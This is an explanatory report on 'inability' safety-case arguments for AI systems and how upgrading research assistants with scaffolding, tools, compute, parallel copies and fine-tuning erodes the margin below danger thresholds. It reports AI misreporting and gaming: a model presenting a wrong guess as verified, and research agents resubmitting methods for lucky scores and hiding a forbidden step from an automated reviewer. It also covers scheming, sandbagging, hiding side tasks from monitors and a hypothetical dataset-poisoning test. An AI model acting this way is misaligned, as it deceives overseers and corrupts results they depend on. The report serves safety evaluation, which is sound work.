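# Making AI research assistants more useful without losing the argument that they are too weak to be dangerous

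## What an inability argument claims and why developers want help from models it covers

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them or using them internally. If a model does badly enough on those tests, the company can argue that it is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, no matter who uses it or what the model tries to do. Researchers call this an inability argument. The same companies want their models to do research, including AI safety research, so they give them tools, software that lets them work alone for hours, and further training. Each improvement may also reduce the weakness the argument depends on.

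Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, went through both stages. In the system card, its report on the model's testing, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 could not replace the few experts who can design a new biological weapon, and that it could not automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic gave two reasons for the judgment about AI research, both carried over from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it could attribute to the model, and the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

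In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then set up Opus 4.8 as a safety researcher. They gave it a literature survey, a notes file that persists between sessions, a shared forum and leaderboard, and enough computing power to train small models. Five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for training methods that would fix known faults such as deception or flattery of the user. Each copy cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour for ideas to use as a comparison.

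Inability was only part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.8, and it applied only to some dangers. Anthropic did not rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and relied on safeguards against that risk. It also considered sabotage by the model a real concern, and rated the risk as low partly because the model had behaved well in tests.

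### Safety cases and the premises of the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Developers of nuclear plants and aircraft have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. The system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing case. The paper's example of an objective is keeping the chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year.

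*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe, using the example of a robber and a diamond. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. A control argument holds that the system could not cause one given the restrictions around it, just as a robber in jail could not steal the diamond. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause a catastrophe but would not, like a robber who could steal the diamond but does not. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers who are at least as credible as human judges, as when the head of the security firm vouches that the diamond is safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as models grew stronger.

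Inability asks nothing of the guards or of the robber's character. It therefore has to hold even if someone publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and strips away every restriction. In the standard form that Clymer and colleagues give it, the argument has six premises:

1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, has identified ways in which users or the AI system could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them.
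2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe tests chosen so that a system which fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training aimed at passing them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as it is in use.
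6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous strategies, compared with real users and with the system itself.

The premises that matter most to anyone who wants a better research assistant are that fine-tuning draws out the model's abilities and that the model stays incapable while people keep changing it.

A demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may have prompted badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers therefore fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of the task and see whether it still fails. Even this can mislead. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, imagine a model that is best at hard physics problems when it simulates them on a computer. Training it on pen-and-paper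 solutions would make it less likely to try simulation, so the test would understate what it can do. The demonstrations may also be too few or too alike, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Clymer and colleagues conceded that the conditions under which fine-tuning works as a test were not well understood.

The premise about modification covers learning during deployment as well as deliberate changes. One example is a model that cannot develop a biological weapon until training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors lets it infer the missing steps. Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and retry, falls under the premise about the red team. Testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for a task, so they have to show that better scaffolding would not make the model dangerous. In most of the examples,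 outside users find an improvement by accident or by looking for one. With a research assistant, the developer itself is looking for improvements and has a strong incentive to find them.

Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers objected that DeepMind had not made clear whether "model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolding, long-term memory and tools. They called it a fundamental concern that the safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which the developer would be working to build. They also wanted the case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

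### Proxy tasks, thresholds and the margin of safety

*Safety case template for frontier AI* gives a worked template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. They state their objective in words, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think nobody can yet reliably check a model against a numerical one.

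The argument begins with a scenario made up of an attacker, a method and a target: a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit security holes in critical national infrastructure. It covers the easiest harmful scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver hunts for a hidden string of characters in a practice system. One set tests finding holes and another exploiting them. The threshold is the performance of a cybersecurity apprentice. The non-expert must stay below it even with the model's help, so the testers need to know how apprentices score with only internet search.

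Suppose, with invented numbers, that apprentices solve 40 exercises in 100 and that a non-expert working with the model solves 15. The margin of safety is 25 exercises. A cautious developer might set its threshold at 30, so that a better prompt or tool found after the tests does not take the score straight past 40. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds partly for this reason. They also worry that a hostile state may have training data the testers lacked, such as a private collection of software flaws. Buhl and colleagues outline a buffer that allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus a set amount of extra training. Once the gains exceed this buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

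The score of 15 means little unless the testers tried hard to raise it. To account for sophisticated attackers, the template calls for testers to use tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, over repeated rounds, until more effort brings little improvement. It also calls for testing the model as an autonomous agent, because an attacker with some skill could build one. Commercial pressure gives a company in a hurry a reason to choose tasks that its model fails. The proposed remedy is for outsiders to validate the choice of tasks.

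The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a plain summary of the same work, adds that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. In the example, a tester may have set the threshold a few exercises too high, or the model may be holding back a little. Either error could change the conclusion if the model scores 38, but not if it scores 15.

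### Three dangers

A developer who makes an inability argument has to name what the model cannot do, which depends on the danger. If the danger is that the model will help people who want weapons or mean to attack computers, it must be unable to raise a person's abilities past some level. Anthropic sets two such levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to make a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, puts the company's most capable model at that date above the first level and, with some uncertainty, below the second. The company therefore no longer has an inability argument for known weapons and depends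 on its safeguards.

The developer also chooses where to set the threshold. Before assessing Opus 4.8, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons, changing it from a model that can significantly help expert-backed teams to one that can substitute for specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification and holds that its earlier arguments still work under the new wording. Read literally, the new threshold is higher, so a model that stays below it might have crossed the old one.

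For sabotage by the model, which needs no human wrongdoer, the argument is that the model could not do serious damage from a position of trust inside a company or government without someone catching it in time. Anthropic (2025) argued this for Claude Opus 4, citing two weaknesses and one claim about character. The model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when testers told it to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. In one test, the model had to do a harmless job and a harmful side job without alerting a monitor, but when it reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the side job. Anthropic admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's best performance, and said that the evidence was less reassuring about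 one-off acts than about long, careful plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, still opens its sabotage case with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

Automated AI research can be dangerous without a malicious user or a deceitful model. The fear is that fast progress, in AI itself or in fields such as weapons development, could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For an inability argument to hold, the model must be unable to do the work of a large, first-rate research team or to speed that work up dramatically. Developers are least sure of this for their newest models. The evaluation nonprofit METR thinks it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research (METR, 2026), but its *Review of the "Risks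 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared its research threshold met because of models it expects to build. Automated research is also the danger closest to a research assistant's job, since experiments that make a model safer require much the same engineering as experiments that make it more capable.

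### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm

A model might be incapable of sabotage because it cannot plot, or because it can plot but cannot do the damage. Balesni and colleagues keep these apart. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and write the risk as a product of three probabilities:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it schemes)

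An argument from scheming inability is meant to show that the first factor is close to zero, and an argument from harm inability is meant to show the same of the last. The middle factor concerns trustworthiness, and in 2024 the authors considered the science of trustworthiness too immature to support a safety case.

On their account, scheming takes two steps of reasoning. The model has to realize that someone with opposing goals can interfere with its own. It then has to respond by playing along for now, evading or disabling the oversight, or trying to change the other party's goals. A model that fails at this even when it has a goal and a strong incentive cannot scheme. A model that succeeds only by spelling out its plan in text that a monitor can read is an intermediate case, which they consider easier to guard against than a model that can disguise its reasoning or do it silently.

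Balesni and colleagues point out a gap in the scheming inability argument. A person could train a model to slip security holes into code even if the model could never have devised such a plan itself. The argument therefore needs to be paired with other evidence, such as evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data.

In a harm inability argument, a developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. The usual tests for weapons and hacking skills are not enough to show this. Balesni and colleagues add tests of whether a model can weaken the security or oversight of AI systems, fake or omit research findings convincingly, or persuade powerful people to take extreme actions. A developer can also limit the claim to one setting. For example, a superhumanly persuasive model cannot use that skill if it only sorts items into categories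 and has no space to write anything else.

In their worked example, both arguments fail for an imagined agent that builds training data for other models inside an AI company and can finish tasks that would take an engineer six to eight hours. The testers fine-tune it on half of their evaluations and score it on the other half. It does well on most tests of visible scheming, and people will not always read its reasoning at work, so the developer cannot claim scheming inability. It also passes many tests of sabotage. When the testers tell it to poison a dataset so that payments go to a digital wallet it controls, it succeeds about half the time, so the developer cannot claim harm inability either and has to rely on monitoring. The numbers are hypothetical, but the authors expected real agents of that strength by early 2026, and a research assistant does roughly this kind of job.

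DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and an adequate understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Outside reviewers disputed the need for such stealth by citing two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were caused by changes that passed ordinary checks, and neither required cunning. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, and accidents differ from deliberate sabotage. The CrowdStrike case is harder to dismiss. If one careless change can do that much damage, a deliberate one might not need exceptional stealth, and a test showing that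 a model lacks such stealth would then prove less than DeepMind wanted.

### Why work from a weak model is attractive

Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method makes models more honest. If the system is capable of scheming, its developer has to consider that it may have rigged the experiment, hidden a bad result or steered the project in a useless direction. Checking for this could take as much work as redoing the research. If the system can't scheme, deliberate sabotage like this is very unlikely, and the developer can review the work much as it would review a junior colleague's.

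This matters for a plan that several AI safety researchers have proposed, in which each generation of AI systems helps show that the next one is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which the first agent supplies evidence that the second is not scheming, the second does the same for the third, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. The whole chain depends on the first agent not scheming. Its developers could try to show that it has good intentions, but that is close to the problem the chain is meant to solve. Showing that it is too weak to scheme is a more modest task, and tests for this already exist.

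Only some kinds of inability provide this benefit. Evidence that a model cannot help build a weapon does not show whether it would tamper with a safety experiment. To assess that risk, a developer needs evidence of scheming inability, or evidence of harm inability that includes tests of research sabotage.

A model that is too weak to be dangerous can also be wrong. During internal use of Opus 4.8, a researcher asked it to check which model had produced a set of transcripts. A helper copy could not find out and guessed. Opus 4.8 reported the guess, which was wrong, as something it had verified itself. Bowkis and colleagues expect problems even if models do not scheme, because much safety research consists of judgments that people are bad at checking, such as how far a laboratory result will carry over to a stronger system. Training a model for human approval removes only the mistakes that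 reviewers notice. Copies of one model also tend to share their errors, so ten studies by those copies that agree may be little better evidence than one.

Agents also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and threw out 2.4% for it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues would not call this scheming, since their definition allows for isolated cheating. But these agents did corrupt results and hide it, so an employer can infer from scheming inability only that a sustained secret plan is unlikely, not that an agent won't take a dishonest shortcut. The work still needs checks that do not depend on the agent's own account.

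The larger difficulty is that weak models are of limited use. Clymer and colleagues thought inability arguments could give strong confidence but would scale poorly, because a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some dangerous abilities. The two Claude models show that developers can want the same ability an inability argument says is missing. In 2025 Anthropic based its reassurance about Opus 4 partly on the model's unreliability in tasks longer than tens of minutes. A year later Chen and colleagues needed Opus 4.8 to work unattended for long periods, so they had it work on research problems for up to two days, in fresh sessions linked by a notes file.

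## When improving an assistant weakens the argument and when it does not

Giving Opus 4.8 a notes file and two days to work did not necessarily weaken claims about what it could not do, because its testers may already have tested it that way. As Clymer and colleagues describe it, an inability argument has to hold for the best setup anyone could realistically provide. If the model fails the danger tests even with a notes file, several parallel copies and two full days, a research team can use the same setup without weakening the argument. If testers gave it only an hour and a command line, the argument doesn't cover the research team's stronger setup, because nobody has tested it.

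### Covered and uncovered improvements

An improvement does not weaken the argument if the danger tests already included it or something at least as powerful, or if the developer left enough room below the threshold for the gain it brings. How any other improvement weakens the argument depends on where the extra ability comes from.

Sometimes an improvement reveals an ability that the model already had and the testers missed, which means the original argument was already unsound. For example, to compare models over time, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits them to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes) per hacking task, and it warns that this limit understates what the best models can do. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a developer who used such scores in an inability argument would have to adjust them upward to account for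 the missing ability.

In other cases the change gives the model a new ability. Training on laboratory records, for example, can teach it techniques that its earlier training data did not contain. The original tests may have been accurate at the time, and more effort would not have found the ability. The argument can account for such a change only through a new test or an allowance for later gains.

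A thin margin is a problem in either case, because a model that scores just below the threshold can cross it after a few ordinary improvements, none of which would cause concern on its own.

When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, it relied on its earlier conclusion that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and run out of control. It judged the new model to be such an increment, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives", where affordances are the things a model has access to. A new kind of access or training would presumably have required a new assessment.

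### The margin condition

Whether the argument survives an improvement comes down to a sum:

c + u + g < T

Here c is the ability that the tests measured, u is the further ability that better testing of the same model would have found, g is the gain from later improvements, and T is the threshold. All four refer to the dangerous ability, so an improvement that makes the assistant much better at research but no better at the dangerous task adds nothing to g.

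Adding up gains requires a common unit, and the length of tasks a model can handle is a convenient one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If developers count doublings of this horizon, a step from 8 hours to 16 is as large as a step from 16 to 32.

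Suppose testers put a model at 8 hours and the threshold is 64 hours, a margin of three doublings. The developer estimates that the testers missed half a doubling. The research team then adds better scaffolding and a memory system, each worth one doubling on the dangerous tasks. Together with the testers' shortfall, these use up 2.5 doublings, which puts the model at about 45 hours and leaves a margin of half a doubling. A third improvement of the same size would take the model past the threshold, to about 90 hours, and the argument would no longer hold.

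The table follows this model, counting doublings from one hour, so that 8 hours is 3 and the threshold of 64 hours is 6.

| Stage (invented figures) | c | u | g | Sum | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Two improvements added | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Same assistant tested again | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Third improvement added | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

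Testing the assistant again moves the two gains from g into c, but the room left stays at 0.5. The new test is still useful because it replaces estimates of the gains with measurements. It might show that the two improvements overlap and add only 1.5 doublings together, leaving more room than the developer thought, or that they add more than estimated, leaving less. Retesting doesn't move the model further from the threshold, so a developer who treats each successful retest as a fresh start and approves one more doubling each time will eventually cross it.

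Real estimates are much less precise. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 1.1 doublings above the central estimate, so a cautious developer who used it would lose more than a third of a three-doubling margin before allowing for any shortfall or later gains.

The shortfall is even harder to estimate, because the testers would have fixed it if they had known where it was. They can get some idea of its size by seeing how much another team, another scaffold or a larger budget adds. If the developer has published the model's weights, g also has to include the gains from any method that anyone may later invent. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that no group of testers can stand in for the whole machine learning research community.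 A developer that keeps the weights secure can instead watch for better methods and repeat its tests as they appear.

### Early estimates of the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to estimate g in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published methods of improving a finished model: teaching it to use tools, prompting it better, adding scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and fine-tuning it on better data. Because the methods had been tested on different benchmarks, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same result without the method. If an improved model trained with computing power C performs as well as an ordinary model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C.

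One example is Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues studied helped more than a fivefold increase would have. The fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who could never have trained the model themselves could afford to improve it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, in which developers start protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

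They ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single figure, and did not know how much the methods would achieve together. In one case they describe, developers added six improvements in turn to a small code-writing model. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps slightly lowered the score. A developer who measured each improvement separately and added up the gains could easily have got the total wrong.

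METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as building a simple website or fixing a server. Before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, GPT-4 solved 5% of them in a basic scaffold. The June 2023 version solved 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score only to 38%, and the difference could have been due to chance.

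METR tentatively concluded that a developer's own training matters a great deal, and that outsiders struggle to add much once that training is good. However, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it expected that substantial gains remained. Two popular agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so a tester who had picked one of them would have unknowingly underestimated what the model could do.

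The agents in that study stopped improving before using 500,000 tokens on a task. Later models can benefit from a hundred times as many, so the finding that outside effort adds little may no longer hold.

### Scaffolding and tools

Better scaffolding lets an assistant break a research question into steps, try another approach when one fails, and have one copy check another's work. A model needs much the same persistence to carry out a cyberattack, sabotage a company's systems or automate AI research. The red team's scaffolding therefore has to be nearly as good as the research team's. How demanding this is depends on how much scaffolding improves performance, and two measurements from 2026 suggest different answers.

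*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked in three scaffolds: a simple loop of acting and looking at the result; a team of planner, actor and rater; and a setup that wrote a plan and then carried it out. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs affected by a software fault are counted as failures instead of left out. The simple loop had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, with gaps of 4 to 6 points.

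Among the three Anthropic models, the strongest gained most from the more elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions. The results did not support Starace's prediction, made before collecting any data, that scaffolding would matter less for stronger models.

METR (2026) compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the agent software that Anthropic and OpenAI make for programmers, and found that the choice had almost no effect. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Both products are meant mainly for people who check in on the work. When GPT-5 ran unattended in Codex, it sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

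These results conflict less than they seem to. Starace ran the models with their reasoning mode switched off, so a separate planning step could probably help more. METR compared the commercial products with scaffolds it already knew suited each model. Replacing a poor scaffold can improve performance a lot, while swapping one good scaffold for another may improve it very little. If so, testers need to try more than one scaffold, but they don't need to find the best one.

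Tools more directly change what an assistant can do. With web access it can find papers and datasets, and with a place to run code it can carry out experiments as well as propose them. Web access might also supply a step that someone trying to make a weapon was missing, and almost any cyberattack involves running code. This affects the premise about proxy tasks, because a model's failure on a test without internet access is weak evidence about a plan that uses the internet.

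Some tools give a model abilities that no prompt could. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, including a liquid-handling robot, which let it do work it could otherwise only have described. Given a short request, such as one to make ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure, write instructions for the robot, and detect mistakes in its own code.

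Giving an assistant new permissions, such as a password for the company's computing cluster, doesn't make it more skilled. A full inability argument already allows for such access, so the password matters only if the developer had limited the claim of inability to one narrow setting.

### Long runs, more computing time and many copies

A training experiment may run overnight, and to continue the work in the morning, the assistant needs a record of what the experiment was for. Notes files help with this, as does compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its working record with its own summary. These aids most increase the dangers that also take a long time, such as breaking into a large network one computer after another, gradual sabotage, or doing whole research projects without people.

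Long runs make it harder to assume that the model stays incapable as it learns. Testers might fine-tune a model on short tasks, see it fail, and conclude that it lacks the ability. Redwood Research describes how that conclusion could be wrong, especially for a model that keeps updating an internal memory as it works. Such a model might be able to learn over a month on the job because skills from shorter tasks carry over, even though its developers never managed to train it on anything that long. Fine-tuning on short tasks would not necessarily reveal that ability.

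Longer runs also use more computing power, and the 2026 evidence is strongest on the effects of that increase. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits, and used compaction and repeated chances to submit an answer. They also drew on earlier AISI results from hacking tests. Scores kept rising well past the usual limits in hacking, advanced mathematics and work at a computer terminal. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, partly because they could solve harder tasks.

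AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain by time horizon, which it defines more strictly than Kwa and colleagues do, as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. If the testers of the invented model had set their token budget too low in the same way, that alone would have used up nearly all of the margin of 3 doublings.

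The gain is so large because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for both research and serious harm. In one simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. This puts the argument's simplest premise, that the model fails the proxy tasks, at risk, because the model may only have run out of tokens.

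A single attempt with a larger token budget is inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Testing costs more because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. A realistic test therefore has to include budgets of this size.

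More time does not always help. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. If so, extra time should help with hacking and with research that has a clear numerical score, but help less with research that depends on judgment. It may also do little for weapons work in which each step must wait for a laboratory result.

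Other evidence suggests that extra computing time has limited benefits even for software tasks. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, 32 million instead of 8 million, its time horizon hardly changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off in models from every period it examines. It estimates that a developer who uses a tenth as much compute for training needs about 25 times as much to run the model at the same performance. More computing time can get a model past a threshold it is already close to, but it is a poor way to make a weak model strong.

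A developer can also divide the computing power among many copies. A research team can have each copy try a different idea and share what it finds, as Chen and colleagues did with five copies. For a dangerous task, the number of attempts may matter more than cooperation between copies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model succeeds at such a task in 2% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 would be 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. Testers who reported only the average success rate would make the model seem almost incapable of the task.

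Real copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Somebody also has to recognize the one success among the failures. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks where the model works in an environment that changes as it acts. Most research and hacking involve such environments. But McFadyen and colleagues only pooled separate attempts, and copies that divide up a job and communicate might achieve more.

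Running many copies of an assistant could therefore undermine two premises of the argument. A group of copies may succeed at a proxy task that one copy fails, and a red team that doesn't know how to organize a group will miss what it can do.

### Fine-tuning on research tasks

Further training can teach an assistant which experiments are worth running, how to tell when one has gone wrong, and when to abandon an idea. Of all the improvements, it is the most likely to add ability rather than only draw out what the model already had, which directly conflicts with the premise that the model stays incapable as people modify it. Research skills such as finding faults in unfamiliar code and finishing a long project are also useful to attackers and to anyone who wants to build more capable AI.

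A research team that fine-tunes a model by rewarding good results, however the model gets them, may also find methods that testers missed because they relied on human demonstrations. Redwood Research gives an example from one set of AI research tasks, in which agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

It is hard to tell after training whether the model learned a new skill or already had it. A skill that appears after a handful of examples was probably there before, while one that takes thousands of new records was probably learned. The difference matters for the safety case because, if the model already had the skill, the earlier tests missed it. The testing methods then need repair, and other models that went through the same tests may also have abilities that were missed.

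The evidence on how much fine-tuning helps is old. The 2026 measurements of scaffolding and computing time did not involve fine-tuning, so the best guides are METR's finding about OpenAI's training of GPT-4 and an example from Davidson and colleagues. In that example, researchers in 2022 fine-tuned language models on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific papers and mathematics, using about a tenth of the computing power of the original training. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 540 billion on two hard sets of mathematics and science problems. On two easier sets, the estimated gain was far smaller, about the same as from five times as much training.

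Because of that unevenness, the size of an improvement in research does not establish whether a dangerous ability has grown, or by how much. The developer has to measure g on the dangerous tasks themselves.

### A danger test built like a research project

Testers can look for dangerous abilities with the same setup that a long research project would use, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's security experts asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, and web access, and it ran in the standard version of Codex with up to 64 subagents (helper copies that take on parts of a job). The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer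 ideas.

Astra needed 29 hours to succeed against a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to succeed against the official release. It needed less than 12 hours for the operating system. A test that stopped after one day would have recorded a failure on the browser.

The setup is at least as generous in most respects as the one Chen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8. If Astra had failed, OpenAI could have let a research team use 64 subagents for a day or more without adding new cyberattack risk. But Astra did not fail, and OpenAI gave it the highest rating on its scale for that risk.

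Even so, the tests excluded human help, because OpenAI wanted to see what Astra could do alone. People who search for security flaws with AI usually steer it, suggest where to look and stop it from wasting time on dead ends. An expert working with Astra might do better, and a research assistant normally works with experts. OpenAI also calls its evaluations "a lower bound" and says that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability.

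OpenAI's tests for automated AI research used much smaller setups. In one, Astra had five hours and a single graphics processor to improve a small language model, half the time allowed in the full version of the test. In another, it had one processor to speed up a small training run. These tests are easy to repeat and score, and OpenAI judged from its whole set of tests that Astra was below its danger threshold for automated AI research. But a team that gave Astra 64 subagents and two days to work on training methods would be well outside the conditions of both tests, even though OpenAI had already used a very similar setup to test Astra's hacking.

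## First view: test the assistant at full strength and keep a margin

OpenAI could have given Astra 64 subagents and two days for its AI research tests as well. On one view, developers should run every danger test this way. The developer tests the research assistant itself, with the same tools, running time, number of copies and training that the research team uses, and tries to make it even more capable. If the assistant stays far enough below the danger threshold, the team can use it without weakening the inability argument. The developer tests it again when the tools or training improve.

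If this approach works, the developer gives up the least, because it doesn't have to remove skills from the assistant, settle for a weaker model or trust the model's intentions. Testing is also easier for a research assistant than for a public product. A company that sells a model has to guess what its customers will build around it, but a company that makes an assistant for its own researchers can test it with the same scaffolding and tools they use.

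A serious test can also show before release that an assistant is no longer too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI gave Astra its top rating for cyberattack risk before releasing it, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating called for stronger safeguards.

### Testers as stand-ins

A danger test measures how well a model performs for its testers, but the inability argument is about what other people, or the model itself, might do later. Joshua Clymer, in the essay on elicitation for Redwood Research, explains how a developer can use test results to support that argument. The developer replaces each person or model it has no reason to trust with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. If the substitute can't cause the harm, the original presumably can't either.

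Clymer divides elicitation into two kinds, depending on whether the substitute stands in for people or for the model. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. A red team stands in for those people, and the method works if the team has more labor and skill than they do. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing. If somebody later publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too.

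Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do when something in its work brings out dangerous behavior, even if nobody asks for harm. The developer tests a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could. One way to make this version is to train a "helpful-only" model, which also carries out harmful requests, and prompt it to do the dangerous task. This training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance shows up in many tasks where the developer can train against it. The training may not work on a model that underperforms only on the few tests that matter most.

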